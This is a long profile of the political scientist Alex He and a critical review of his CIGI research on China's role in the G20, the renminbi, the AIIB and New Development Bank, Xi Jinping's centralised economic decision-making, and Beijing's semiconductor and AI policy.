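# Alex He: from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences to research on China's digital governance at CIGI

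## Education, posts in China and the move to CIGI

Xingqiang (Alex) He is a political scientist who writes about China's economic and technology policy for readers outside China. He earned his doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, and later worked there. In 2014 he joined the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Canada. His early work at CIGI was on China's role in the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of major economies. He then wrote about how the Chinese government makes economic policy, and since about 2022 he has turned to technical standards, data and artificial intelligence.

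Alex He learned his profession at CASS, which advises the Chinese leadership, before he began explaining that leadership's decisions to officials and researchers in North America. Readers of his work may reasonably wonder how close he ever was to policy makers in Beijing, and whether his tie to CASS ended when he moved to Canada.

Alex He is easy to confuse with Jingwei Alex He, a professor of public policy at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). According to HKUST's *Jingwei Alex HE*, the professor holds a doctorate from the National University of Singapore and works on health and social policy in East Asia.

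### Training and posts in China

The fullest outline of He's early career is *Alex He*, a one-page biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which reports to the US Congress. It accompanies his written statement to the commission in January 2022. CIGI prints almost the same text in his papers. Several of the dates are missing.

He taught at Yuxi Normal University, a provincial university in Yunnan, in southwest China. USCC mentions the job after his doctorate but with the word "previously", so it probably came first. The biography doesn't give the years he taught there, his subject or his rank. His doctorate, in international politics, is from the graduate school of CASS, and its year is also missing. The only known date is 2004, when he was a visiting doctoral student at the Centre of American Studies at the University of Hong Kong, so he cannot have finished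 his doctorate before then.

In 2008 Macau's Research Center for Development Strategies took him on as a guest researcher, and he stayed until 2009. From 2009 to 2010 he was a visiting scholar in Washington, DC, at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies, which belongs to Johns Hopkins University. Scholars usually take such posts while they hold a job elsewhere, so he may already have been on the staff of CASS, but USCC does not date his appointment there. By the time he left he was a senior fellow and associate professor at its Institute of American Studies. (CIGI's note for his 2016 book has "research fellow and associate professor". The two English titles probably translate the same Chinese rank.)

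He studied at a centre for American studies in Hong Kong, spent a year in Washington and worked in a Chinese academy's institute devoted to the United States. In 2009 he also co-wrote *A History of China-U.S. Relations*, published in China. This suggests that his specialism in Beijing was America and its dealings with China, and that China's own economic policy-making, for which readers abroad know him, became his main subject later. He now works on China at a Canadian institute.

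### How close CASS is to power

CASS reports to the State Council, China's central government. It employs scholars who publish academic research, trains graduate students such as He, and sends policy proposals up to the government. He (2022) gave his own view of its standing in *Statement for the Record Before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, which sorts China's policy research bodies into an inner circle and an outer circle.

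The inner circle consists of research offices inside the central machinery of party and government. He named four:

- the Policy Research Office of the Communist Party's Central Committee
- the State Council Research Office
- the Development Research Center of the State Council
- the office of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, the party body that coordinates economic policy and does research of its own

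He put everything else in the outer circle, including CASS, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Central Party School, research institutes in universities and the military, and think tanks outside the government.

CASS and the Development Research Center both come under the State Council, and He counted them as the two most significant research institutions in economic policy. He placed only CASS in the outer circle, because the Development Research Center is "closer to the center of economic policy making" and sees more internal government information. CASS has more research capacity and talent, and it can send proposals to the central offices of the party and the State Council through its own channels, but it knows less about what officials there are already considering.

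He then qualified the scheme, arguing that a think tank's influence depends heavily on its personal connections to the main economic policy makers, which cut across the circles. His example is the Economists 50 Forum, a loose group that Liu He and Fan Gang founded in 1998. Liu He later became a vice premier and Xi Jinping's chief economic adviser. The forum brings together economists from CASS, the Development Research Center and the leading universities, and serving and former officials, including central bank governors. It holds private seminars and makes recommendations to senior policy makers, and some of its economists have gone on to high office. A well-connected professor at CASS may therefore have more influence than a researcher in an inner-circle office whose work senior officials don't read.

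The division is useful as a rough guide, and it is plausible coming from someone who worked at one of the institutions it covers. But He only asserted his comparison of CASS with the Development Research Center. He cited no policy that either body changed and did not try to measure access or influence.

By his own map, He belongs in the outer circle, in American studies, which is some way from economic policy. That makes it less likely that he was an insider with private knowledge of how the leadership decides. The footnotes to his statement support this, since they cite Chinese government websites, the Chinese business press, American news reports and published economics, all of which are public. His training helps him read the Chinese sources. He told the commission that English versions of important Chinese speeches and documents are often missing or poor, and he urged Washington to get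 more of its China specialists to learn Chinese.

### CIGI and the work of a fellow

CIGI describes itself as independent and non-partisan. It has received money from the Government of Canada, the Government of Ontario and its founder, Jim Balsillie, a former co-chief executive of the company that made the BlackBerry. The notices in its publications do not break this funding down by amount or year, so they do not show how much CIGI depends on any one funder. Each of He's papers carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the author's and may differ from those of CIGI and its board.

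A fellow at such an institute does research much as an academic does, but writes for people who make or influence policy. *China's Goals in the G20* (He, 2014), his first known paper there, appeared in September 2014, which fits the year CIGI gives for his arrival. Since then he has written long research papers, a book, shorter commentary and the statement to the US commission, his first submission to that body.

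He has also helped produce CIGI's annual workshops on digital governance in China, which began in November 2022. According to CIGI's *Digital Governance in China* (2023), the first brought together academics from Leiden, Singapore and Tsinghua, analysts from European and American think tanks, and officials from Canada's foreign ministry. He attended but had no speaking slot on the agenda, and he wrote the report with Robert Fay, who then ran CIGI's work on the digital economy. CIGI cautions that the report represents neither a consensus nor the views of any individual. Claims in these workshop reports are therefore weaker evidence of He's own views than claims in papers he wrote alone.

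The title of fellow is a poor guide to the terms of employment. In the same report, CIGI's senior fellows include a law professor in Singapore, an associate professor in Ottawa and the head of a consulting firm. The report lists only the CIGI post for He, which is consistent with CIGI being his main job, though some other fellows listed without an outside post may have had one.

### Did he leave CASS in 2014?

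CIGI's biographies place his time at CASS before he joined CIGI. But a November 2016 note about him in *Chinese Footprints on Global Economic Governance?*, a post on the blog of the German Institute of Development and Sustainability, describes him as a research fellow at CIGI who "is also an associate professor" at the CASS Institute of American Studies.

The blog's biography mentions He's new book, *The Dragon's Footprints* (He 2016), which had come out in paperback only weeks earlier, on 17 October, so someone had revised the biography recently. In the book's author note, CIGI put the CASS post in the past tense. Whoever updated the blog's version may have added the book and left an old line unchanged. Alternatively, He may have kept a formal position in Beijing, perhaps on leave, after he started work in Canada. CIGI usually says he held the CASS post "prior to joining", which does not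 strictly exclude this.

He probably stopped working at CASS in 2014, since CIGI has given the same account for years and only the blog contradicts it. He may, however, have kept a nominal post there until 2016. If he did, he wrote his early papers and his book on China's role in the world economy while holding a position at a Chinese state academy, which readers of those works would want to know.

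### Changes of title and of field

He was a research fellow at CIGI for at least his first eight years. He still had that title in January 2022, when he wrote to the US commission, and that April, according to the author note in *The Digital Silk Road and China's Influence on Standard Setting* (He 2022). The report on the November 2022 workshop gives his title as senior fellow in both the author note and the list of participants.

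He's title changed sometime between April 2022 and the publication of the first workshop report in 2023. CIGI may not yet have promoted him by the day of the workshop, because it has updated job titles after an event. For example, CIGI's *Digital Governance* (2024), which covers a workshop held in December 2023, lists Fay as managing director "until February 2024".

His listed fields of expertise changed in the same interval.

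| Date of note | Published with | Title at CIGI | Fields listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | He, *The Dragon's Footprints* | Research fellow | China and the G20; China and global economic governance; domestic politics |
| November 2016 | He, blog post | Research fellow | China's foreign economic policy |
| January 2022 | USCC biography | Research fellow | China and global economic governance; the G20; domestic politics and its role in foreign economic policy; Canada-China economic relations |
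| April 2022 | He, paper on the Digital Silk Road | Research fellow | As in January 2022 |
| 2023 | CIGI, first workshop report | Senior fellow | Digital governance in China, then the four fields of 2022 |
| 2024 | CIGI, second workshop report | Senior fellow | As in 2023 |

Alex He's biography was updated to put digital governance first among his research interests, and it kept all the earlier ones. The update came after his research had already changed. His April 2022 paper is about technical standards for 5G networks, artificial intelligence and data centres, but the biography printed in it still describes him as a specialist in the G20 and economic policy. The biography had been updated by 2023, when He (2023) examined Beijing's rules on data in *State-Centric Data Governance in China*.

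CIGI took up digital policy before Alex He did. In the April 2022 paper, the institute already described its purpose as providing "policy solutions for the digital era". It is therefore unclear how far he followed his own curiosity and how far he followed the institute's priorities. The subject was close to his earlier one, China's foreign economic policy, because the Digital Silk Road is part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

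The latest dated confirmation of his post is *Digital Governance in China* (He, Kalash and Samson, 2025), a report on the third workshop, held in November 2024. He wrote it with CIGI's research director for the digital economy and CIGI's president. In 2025 he was still a senior fellow, and digital governance was still first among his fields. He probably holds the same position in 2026.

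## China's part in global economic governance: the G20 work and the 2016 book

In his first years at CIGI, Alex He studied what the Chinese government wanted from the institutions that manage the world economy. The main ones are the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble; the World Bank, which lends for development; and the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States and its allies had the most influence over their design and still dominate the IMF and the World Bank.

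A rising power can join such institutions, accepting the existing rules in return for a seat. It can try to reform them by staying in and pressing for more votes or different rules, or replace them by building rivals and moving its money and effort elsewhere. Reform and replacement can look alike, because a government that wants reform may found a new institution to put pressure on an old one. A good test of its aim is whether it keeps paying into the old institution and seeking votes there.

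In 2014, Alex He thought that China wanted to join the system of global economic governance and cautiously reform it. By 2016, China had founded its own development bank, and he had to explain how the bank fitted with that view.

*The Dragon's Footprints*, a 308-page book that He published through CIGI in October 2016, covers China in the G20, the international use of its currency (the renminbi), two new development banks, and trade governance since China joined the WTO in 2001. USCC also lists a Chinese edition. He had already written about most of these topics for CIGI. The 2014 paper covered the G20, a book chapter called *The political logic of RMB internationalization* (He, 2015) covered the currency, and *China in the International Financial System* (He, 2016) covered the banks. The paper on the banks appeared only four months before the book, so the book probably draws heavily on all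 three. The book seems to have had few reviews.

### What China wanted from the G20

Alex He's *China's Goals in the G20* described the G20 as the only economic forum where China could operate on a par with the major Western powers. The G20 has no treaty, permanent staff or weighted votes, and its leaders meet as equals. Their statements are not binding, and bodies such as the IMF carry out much of what they agree. At the IMF, the United States alone can block major changes.

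In Alex He's account, Chinese leaders wanted other G20 members to treat China as an "equal and respected partner", but did not want to lead the group. They saw China as a developing country, strong in trade but weak in finance, with too few people who knew how the international institutions worked. They also feared that G20 commitments would limit their choices at home. Some suspected a trap, including Huo Jianguo, who headed a research institute at the commerce ministry and warned against *peng sha*, or praising someone in order to make him fail.

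His best evidence is from 2009, when Zhou Xiaochuan, the governor of China's central bank, proposed replacing the dollar as a reserve currency with special drawing rights (SDRs). The IMF creates SDRs and values them against a basket of major currencies. Many people abroad took the proposal as an official attack on the dollar. A vice foreign minister, He Yafei, then said it was a discussion among academics and "not the position of the Chinese government", and no policy followed. Alex He concluded that Beijing disliked the dollar system but would not confront the United States over it.

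The dispute over trade imbalances is weaker evidence. In 2010 the US treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, proposed limiting any member's external surplus or deficit to 4 per cent of GDP. China resisted, and the G20 set no common limit. Alex He attributed China's resistance to a fear of losing face, since common targets could give the United States and other developed countries an excuse to criticize it. But Germany, which also had a large surplus, resisted too, so ordinary self-interest explains China's position just as well.

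He also argued that reformers in Beijing used foreign commitments against their opponents at home. Former premier Zhu Rongji had used entry into the WTO to push through market reforms that were otherwise politically impossible. The G20's reviews of its members' policies could help reformers in the same way, though He admitted that the pressure was much lighter.

He worked from speeches, official documents and the writings of Chinese scholars. These are good evidence of the debates in Beijing, but less so of what the leadership had decided. He also mixed description with advice, presenting equal partnership both as China's actual priority and as what it "should strive to be". He may have written partly as an adviser to China. In September 2014 CIGI listed him as a visiting scholar who still held his post at CASS.

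### The Hangzhou summit

China hosted its first G20 summit in Hangzhou in September 2016. Two years earlier, He had expected a Chinese presidency to give more weight to trade, energy and the financing of infrastructure. Trade and infrastructure were on the agenda, but he had not named its two most prominent items, structural reform and innovation.

He described the result that November in his post for the German Institute of Development and Sustainability. He wrote that structural reform, meaning lasting changes to how an economy works, was the top priority. Members agreed on nine priority areas, 48 guiding principles and a set of indicators to track progress. China also put innovation-driven growth on the agenda for the first time, through a blueprint that covered the digital economy. It promoted green finance and opposed trade protectionism.

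He traced this agenda to Chinese domestic policy. Innovation, openness and inclusive development came from the 13th Five-Year Plan (2016–2020), and structural reform came from the "supply-side" reforms the government had promoted since 2015. The argument is convincing because anyone can compare the documents. ICAS's *G20 Meeting in Hangzhou*, a summary from a Washington research institute, also lists supply-side reform among the presidency's aims. The domestic campaign had not yet begun in 2014, which explains why He's list from that year missed the main item.

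He reported that China opposed formal indicators for assessing members' performance, but also that members adopted indicators for structural reform. He did not explain this apparent conflict. Perhaps Beijing objected only to numerical limits like those Geithner proposed.

He concluded that China had gone from a "follower" to a leader in the G20, a big change from his view in 2014. The Hangzhou summit alone can't support that conclusion, because every host has the largest role in setting that year's agenda. Other observers differed on how much China had achieved. Some saw Xi's government taking the global lead. Before the summit, the Lowy Institute's *G20 Monitor* described a long-term, technical agenda. Luckhurst, in *Implications of China's G20 Presidency for the Asia-Pacific Region*, called the results modest but saw evidence that developing states were gaining influence.

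He was more cautious about how long China's influence would last. The past, present and next hosts of the G20 form a group called the Troika, which helps to shape the agenda. He expected China to keep some influence through it in 2017, under Germany's presidency, and to have less by 2018, under Argentina's. This was a safe forecast because the rotation took China out of the Troika in 2018, when its members were Germany, Argentina and Japan. He did not predict whether other governments would take up China's ideas, which was a harder question.

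### The renminbi

Foreigners will hold a currency if they can easily get it, spend it and sell it. They need trade priced in it, safe assets to keep it in, and large markets where they can trade those assets. They also need to trust that the government will let them take their money out of the country. This was a problem for China, which restricts the flow of investment money across its borders (its capital account).

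In 2014 He focused on the campaign to get the renminbi into the IMF's SDR basket at the 2015 review. Inclusion would mark the renminbi as one of the world's major currencies, though it would not oblige anyone to hold it. He called the goal "likely unrealistic". Other countries held too little of their reserves in renminbi, and he thought China would have to open its capital account faster to qualify.

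Chinese economists disagreed about this. Li Daokui and Xia Bin, then advisers to the central bank, opposed making an open capital account a condition of entry. Yu Yongding, a former adviser, thought the currency did not qualify and that opening up too fast could bring a crisis like the one that followed Japan's late-1980s boom. But he thought the target was useful even if China missed it, because it gave reformers an argument against the banks and political conservatives who opposed financial liberalization.

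China met the target on 30 November 2015, when the IMF's board judged the renminbi "freely usable" and agreed to add it to the basket, according to E-International Relations' *What Next for Renminbi Internationalization*. That test is easier to pass than fully opening the capital account, so he was wrong about the date and overestimated what the IMF would require. He was more accurate about the politics, since China did have to relax some controls to satisfy the IMF. It then tightened them again, and the currency's spread abroad stalled for several years.

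The renminbi's later growth also counts against the idea that opening must come first. Balmas and Howarth write in *Chinese Currency Exceptionalism* that it became the fifth most used currency in global trade and finance although Beijing remained reluctant to liberalize. The government let foreigners invest in Chinese securities through special channels, which kept the flow under its control. In 2015 it also launched a new cross-border payment system, which had grown significantly by 2023, according to Boston University's *Better Understanding the Renminbi's Internationalization*.

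### The two development banks

A multilateral development bank takes capital from its member governments, borrows more on the bond markets and lends the money for projects such as roads and power plants. China helped to found two such banks. The five BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) founded the New Development Bank (NDB), which is based in Shanghai. China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) by itself in October 2013, and the bank opened in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members.

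In his June 2016 paper, He borrowed the term "incremental reform" from Chinese scholars to explain China's new banks. In 2010 the G20 had agreed to give emerging economies more votes at the IMF, but the US Congress held up the change. China then applied pressure from outside through these banks, which would supplement and compete with the existing ones while keeping to similar standards.

He acknowledged that the AIIB could serve China's own interests by finding work abroad for Chinese industries with too much capacity and a use for the country's dollar reserves. The new bank also met a real need. The Asian Development Bank had put Asia's infrastructure needs for 2010–2020 at $8 trillion, and by one estimate that bank and the World Bank could together supply about an eighth of that.

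He examined the voting rules of both banks, and of a $100 billion emergency fund that the BRICS countries set up alongside the NDB.

| Institution | China's share of votes | Votes needed | Can China block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDB, strategic decisions | 20% at the founding | Four of the five founders, with two thirds of all votes | No |
| BRICS emergency fund, loans | 39.5% | A majority of the votes of the lending members | No |
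| AIIB, major decisions | 26.06% | Two thirds of governors, with three quarters of all votes | Yes |

China accepted equality at the NDB, although its economy was larger than the other four combined. In the emergency fund it has the most votes, but the other lenders can still outvote it. If Brazil asks for a loan, for example, Russia, India and South Africa together have 41.95 per cent of the votes against China's 39.5.

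China can veto major decisions at the AIIB because they need three quarters of the votes, and all the other members together have only 73.94 per cent. Shi Yaobin, a deputy finance minister, said that China had not sought the veto, which resulted from the bank's formula and would be diluted as new members joined. Alex He largely accepted this explanation. But governments negotiate formulas and thresholds, and China could have asked for a lower threshold if it did not want a veto.

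Srinivas and Bedford (2025), in *China-Based Multilateral Development Banks and Their Role in Global Development Finance*, find both banks credible and write that China has no unilateral veto. This conflicts with He's account of the AIIB, unless China's share has since fallen below a quarter or Srinivas and Bedford mean a veto over ordinary lending.

In his paper, Alex He argues that Beijing changed its mind about what the AIIB was for. Officials had at first hoped for about 20 Asian members. Chinese commentators talked of exporting surplus capacity and of a Chinese Marshall Plan, after the American aid programme for post-war Europe. Britain joined in March 2015, and Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea followed. China had wanted a technical panel to make the final decisions, but it agreed to a board of directors after Britain complained that a panel would not be transparent.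 At Australia's suggestion, the bank opened its contracts to companies from every country, including non-members. The Chinese press largely stopped talking about surplus capacity.

Alex He used Pakistan as a test case. In 2014 Pakistani media reported that the AIIB would fund the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, a set of projects that India opposed on security grounds. By January 2016 Pakistan's finance minister said that the bank could not, because its rules forbade projects in disputed territory. Alex He inferred that China had kept the bank out to avoid provoking India and had promised Pakistan money from other sources. He had no direct evidence of such a bargain, but the public statements were consistent with one.

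He also covered criticism of the bank. The bank released its draft environmental and social rules on 7 September 2015 and held the first consultation three days later, in English only. Campaign groups objected to the haste and to the lack of an independent body to hear complaints from people harmed by the bank's projects.

Most other researchers agreed with He that China was not trying to replace the existing institutions. Jorgensen and Strube, in *China, the G20 and global economic governance*, expected it to work through both old and new bodies, and Brookings' *China's emerging institutional statecraft* (2017) described it doing so. Wang (2017) found that China had not used the new banks to change the rules fundamentally. Hongying Wang's support is not fully independent, since she was also a CIGI fellow, had commented on He's 2014 paper and co-edited the volume with his renminbi chapter.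 Wang (2019), in *The New Development Bank and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, put more weight on the differences between the two banks and called China's approach "ambiguous", which is a useful caution against reading a single plan into both.

The US Congress approved the IMF changes in December 2015, six months after governments signed the AIIB's founding agreement. The timing fits He's idea of pressure from outside but does not prove it. A later book, *China and the Global Economic Order*, develops a similar idea. According to Boston University's *Book Launch*, it argues that China pressed from inside and outside at once and contributed to reform, but also provoked a reaction from the United States and its allies.

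### Trade after WTO entry

Under WTO rules, a member that cuts a tariff for one country must generally cut it for all members. Countries in a regional agreement keep its benefits to themselves and write rules that outsiders may later have to accept. In 2014 the United States was negotiating two such agreements, the Trans-Pacific Partnership and another with the European Union. Alex He wrote that their standards on intellectual property, labour and the environment effectively shut China out. He relayed a proposal from Chinese scholars that the G20 help finish the Doha Round, the WTO's stalled global trade talks.

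He thought that China had changed from a challenger of the trade system into a "sustainer" because it had gained so much from WTO membership. Those gains give China a motive to keep foreign markets open, but they are weaker evidence that it would open its own. His 2014 paper also has little on the subsidies and state-owned companies that other WTO members complain about.

In January 2017 President Trump took the United States out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which removed much of the pressure that Alex He had described. He's expectation that Beijing would use the G20 to defend open trade held true for longer. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, cited his 2014 paper when it explained that China chose the forum to champion open markets during Trump's presidency because Chinese growth and social stability still depended on access to foreign markets, investment and technology.

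## How Beijing makes economic and technology policy

Alex He's early papers for CIGI explained China's conduct abroad. He then turned to how the leadership in Beijing makes decisions. In December 2018, CIGI published his paper on the decision-making process, and *Top-level Design for Supremacy* (He 2020) examined how Xi Jinping had changed it.

The 2020 paper connects the two subjects through a Communist Party committee that Xi chairs. According to He, this committee made the key decisions on the Belt and Road Initiative, the AIIB and the renminbi's entry into the SDR basket, which he had studied from the outside. The committee also made domestic innovation policy, which became his next topic. His *China's techno-industrial development* (2021) uses the semiconductor industry as a case study. He drew on both papers in his statement of 27 January 2022 to the USCC.

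### Top-level design

Top-level design means planning reform as one system and directing it from the party centre. The phrase entered a major party document in October 2010, two years before Xi became party leader. Alex He reports that Xi had suggested it, and that it probably came from Liu He, who had a background in information science. Liu explained it as a way to advance economic, social and political reforms together, with set goals, priorities and an order for carrying them out. In December 2012 Xi extended it to culture and the environment, arguing that the party has to plan reforms in different areas together because they affect one another.

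Deng Xiaoping, who began China's market reforms in the late 1970s, preferred "crossing the river by feeling the stones", or learning from local experience by trial and error. Xi could not reject Deng's method without seeming to attack the reforms, so the party's reform programme of November 2013 endorsed both trial and error and top-level design. In Alex He's view, the leadership has since practised top-level design often and trial and error much less.

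He also saw a political use for the theory. If every reform depends on the others, whoever leads reform needs power over all of them. But he admitted that Xi may either have gathered power to reform the economy or used reform as a reason to gather power.

The 2020 paper calls the result a modern version of Mao's rule. The comparison is accurate about the concentration of power in one man, but not about how he governs. Mao distrusted the bureaucracy and often went around it, whereas Xi tries to rule through it, according to *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority*, a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2022 annual report.

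### How party groups gained power over the State Council

China has two hierarchies, the party and the government, and Alex He compared them to a company. The Politburo Standing Committee, the party's seven top leaders, resembles a board of directors chaired by Xi. The State Council resembles the executive team, with the premier as general manager.

Central leading groups are party bodies that coordinate policy between the two, with members from both. Mao created the first in the 1950s. Xi set up new ones and strengthened the old, and by 2020 he headed nine. He considered two of them the most important for the economy.

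The party announced the first, the Central Leading Group for Comprehensively Deepening Reform, in November 2013. Xi became its director, and Premier Li Keqiang was one of his deputies. Its members included three other vice premiers, ten ministers, and officials from the courts, the military and the party's anti-corruption body. It had reform offices under local governments, which let the party supervise reform without relying on the State Council's chain of command.

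The other, the Central Leading Group for Financial and Economic Affairs, dates from 1980. In June 2014 the state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had chaired the group's sixth meeting as director, with Li as his deputy. Reports of its meetings had not been public before. Alex He saw the announcement as the point when Xi openly took the lead on economic affairs from the premier. Xi may have been director for some time by then, since the group had met five times before.

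In his 2022 statement, Alex He wrote that Xi had broken a tradition, dating from the 1980s, of premiers directing this group. A footnote in his 2020 paper gives a more complicated history. Zhao Ziyang directed the group as premier and kept the post when he became general secretary. After a failed price reform in 1988, his successor as premier, Li Peng, gradually took control of economic policy without ever holding the post, so the group's director has not always been the person running the economy.

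Later events are better evidence that power moved. Alex He found that the group initiated almost every significant economic policy after June 2014. In March 2018 Xi upgraded both groups to commissions. Liu He, who ran the financial group's office, also became a vice premier in charge of finance, industry and technology. This let him both draft policy for the party and supervise the ministries that carried it out.

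USCC also concluded that economic decisions had moved from the State Council to party bodies, though it relied partly on Alex He's work. He called the financial commission the highest body for coordinating economic policy, but USCC considered the reform commission more important, citing Nis Grünberg of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin. The reform commission covers more subjects, while the financial commission's office drafts the main economic plans.

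### The five-year plan as an example

China's five-year plans set goals for the economy and society. He described how officials and party leaders produce one:

1. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the State Council's planning agency, organizes a mid-term review of the current plan by ministries and local governments.
2. The NDRC leads research across the country, collects proposals and writes a document called "the basic thought" of the next plan. It submits this to the party's Central Committee and the State Council.
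3. The party's financial and economic commission takes over. It organizes a drafting group, usually under the premier, which does more field research and writes a full proposal. The Politburo and its Standing Committee supervise the work.
4. The draft goes out for comment to party departments, central and local governments, the military, retired leaders, business people, economists and the eight small parties that the Communist Party permits.
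5. The drafting group revises the text several times, and party leaders submit it to a full meeting of the Central Committee for approval.

The final vote is usually a formality, because the most powerful leaders have already decided. The important handover comes between the NDRC's research and the drafting. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the NDRC coordinated the planning and made the relevant decisions under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao. The NDRC still gathers the information, but a party body now decides what goes into the plan.

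Alex He judged that the information reaching the leadership was "basically reliable" because so many people contribute. Yet later in the same statement he wrote that officials keep information from their superiors. In 2020 he had been less confident, writing that it was hard to say whether decisions were based on an understanding of the real situation. The 2020 judgement is more convincing, because wide consultation is little help if most of those consulted have the same reason to leave out bad news.

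### Why orders from the top go wrong

Senior leaders usually give only a general direction, and ministries work out the details. He argued that this gives ministries a chance to weaken reforms that would reduce their power. In 2015, for example, the leadership decided to bring private investors into state-owned companies. Five years later the reform had made little progress, and government agencies still controlled the companies' management and personnel.

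Xi tried to overcome such resistance with party discipline and a long anti-corruption campaign. Alex He thought this had made many officials afraid to act. Meeting business people and attracting investment had been a normal part of a local official's job, but now it could look like corruption, so doing nothing was safer. When Xi demanded more effort, some officials pretended to be busy and others enforced orders too rigidly. In the winter of 2017, for instance, Beijing's city government demolished neighbourhoods where many migrant workers lived.

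His 2022 statement gives Covid-19 lockdowns as a more recent example of over-enforcement. Cities shut down over hundreds or dozens of cases, sometimes fewer than ten, because a strict lockdown was the safest choice for an official's career. USCC's report supports this account. By May 2022 the authorities had punished more than 4,000 officials in connection with 51 outbreaks. They also punished some officials in Heilongjiang province for excessive controls, so being too strict also carried a risk.

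Alex He blamed the same system for the slow response to the first outbreak in Wuhan. Officials reported good news, held back bad news and waited for instructions. He thought the top leaders' hesitation in early January 2020 was understandable because the virus was new. His evidence came from public sources, including an article in the Chinese magazine Caixin that has since disappeared from its site. But officials also concealed the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, a decade before Xi took power, so top-level design can't have created the problem. Alex He claimed only that top-level design had made the problem worse.

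He also argued that the emphasis on stability suppresses dissent and so keeps bad policies in place. His example was again Covid-19. In early 2022 the authorities ignored or silenced people who suggested living with the virus, while lockdowns damaged trade, manufacturing and consumption.

He credited Xi with acting on economic problems that Hu's government had discussed for years. Xi's main programme, supply-side structural reform, began in November 2015 and aimed to cut surplus factory capacity, unsold housing, debt and business costs, and to strengthen weak parts of the economy. He found that it reduced capacity in steel and coal, but that private companies bore most of the cuts. The housing policy was meant to lower prices in small cities but instead set off a boom in large ones. Limits on debt made it harder for smaller private companies to borrow. From 2017 the programme's focus moved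 to the weak areas, including robotics and semiconductors.

### Campaigns, chips and private companies

Technology became more urgent in April 2018, when the United States barred its companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer. Alex He compared the shock in Beijing to the American reaction to the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. Xi responded with a nationwide effort to develop "core technologies" at home, which Alex He feared would be self-defeating.

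He began with China's campaign-style policy, which concentrates money, people and other resources on reaching a set goal quickly. It rewards officials for short-term results, but advanced chips need years of research that may fail, so officials have good reason to prefer a new factory to a laboratory. The 2021 study added that academic research had weak links to industry, and that China kept switching between buying foreign technology and developing its own.

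He then argued that the real advances had come from private companies. His example in chips was HiSilicon, a subsidiary of the telecoms company Huawei. In artificial intelligence, 5G networks and big data, he named Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. He concluded that Beijing should rely more on the market and private companies, and that putting more resources into the state-led system would repeat methods that had already failed.

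Good evidence supports what he said about research. *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (2024), a joint study by MERICS and the University of California's IGCC, describes a gap between universities and industry that makes it hard to turn science into technology. In *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025), Wei Shaojun writes that Chinese engineering now rivals that of the United States, Europe and Japan, but that China still produces too little original, foundational innovation. Wei is vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, so he has no obvious reason to play down the country's achievements.

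State funding also led to waste. In *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, Tiffert (2023) lists inefficiency and corruption among the reasons the chip industry had struggled to make a profit. In the summer of 2022, investigators detained or questioned the head of the main national chip fund and four other executives as part of a wider inquiry into the sector. This is evidence of poor management, but not necessarily of the short-term incentives that Alex He described.

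However, the study by IGCC and MERICS also found that Beijing was much better at directing industrial development than at connecting research with industry. Alex He's criticism therefore applies more strongly to basic research than to manufacturing.

### DeepSeek, Huawei and chipmaking

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, surprised its American competitors when it released its R1 model in January 2025. At first sight it is an ideal example for Alex He. It is a private company funded mostly by a hedge fund, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *China's innovation paradox*. No ministry had picked it to lead a national campaign.

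*Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the state more credit for DeepSeek's success. Over the previous decade the government had made AI a national priority and supported it with money, policy incentives and partnerships with companies. On this view, DeepSeek grew out of a system that the state had helped to build. The state probably did help to create the conditions, but the company chose the research and took the risk, and support available to many companies does not explain why this one did so well.

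Huawei is a harder case for him. He counted its 5G work as a private success, whereas Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) counts it as a success of state-led development. Both descriptions are partly right, because a private company can depend on state support. Huawei has become the central force in the state's effort to make chips at home since the United States sanctioned it in 2019, according to MERICS's *Semiconductors*. Much of this work is secret, and IGCC and MERICS's *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) notes that outsiders do not know who does what in production, so they cannot easily separate Huawei's contribution from the state's.

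MERICS puts investment through the national chip fund since 2014 at more than 686 billion yuan, in addition to local government support and private investment. About half came from the fund's third round, which Economics Observatory's *What's happening in China's semiconductor industry* puts at over 344 billion yuan ($47.1 billion).

The best case for state support is that it has been decentralised. IGCC's *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy* argues that local governments back rival companies, which wastes subsidies but also forces the companies to cut costs and innovate, and that the central government later supports the winners. This process helps to explain how China has kept adding manufacturing capacity and produced globally competitive companies despite some notable early failures. Modern Diplomacy's *ChangXin Memory and the Rise of China's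 Semiconductor Ecosystem* describes how one locally backed company, the memory-chip maker ChangXin, has moved towards a stock market listing in Shanghai.

*Semiconductors* (2025), from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, calls this mixture "market-driven but state-commanded". An article in the policy journal American Affairs likewise finds that the chip industry has resisted central planning, and that Beijing has responded with targeted funding and more freedom for companies such as Huawei.

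Beijing is also trying to fix the weak links that Alex He identified in 2021. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) describes schemes that match suppliers with buyers, skilled workers with companies, and companies with research institutes. Its case studies include advanced semiconductors.

This evidence weakens his conclusion. He presented Beijing as choosing between concentrated state effort and private innovation, but it has used private companies to carry out a state programme. He was right that private companies would matter, and probably right that campaigns are bad at producing original research. But nobody can say how the industry would have developed with less state support. American export controls make the effect of that support even harder to judge, because they gave Chinese customers a strong reason to buy from domestic chipmakers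 whether or not the subsidies worked.

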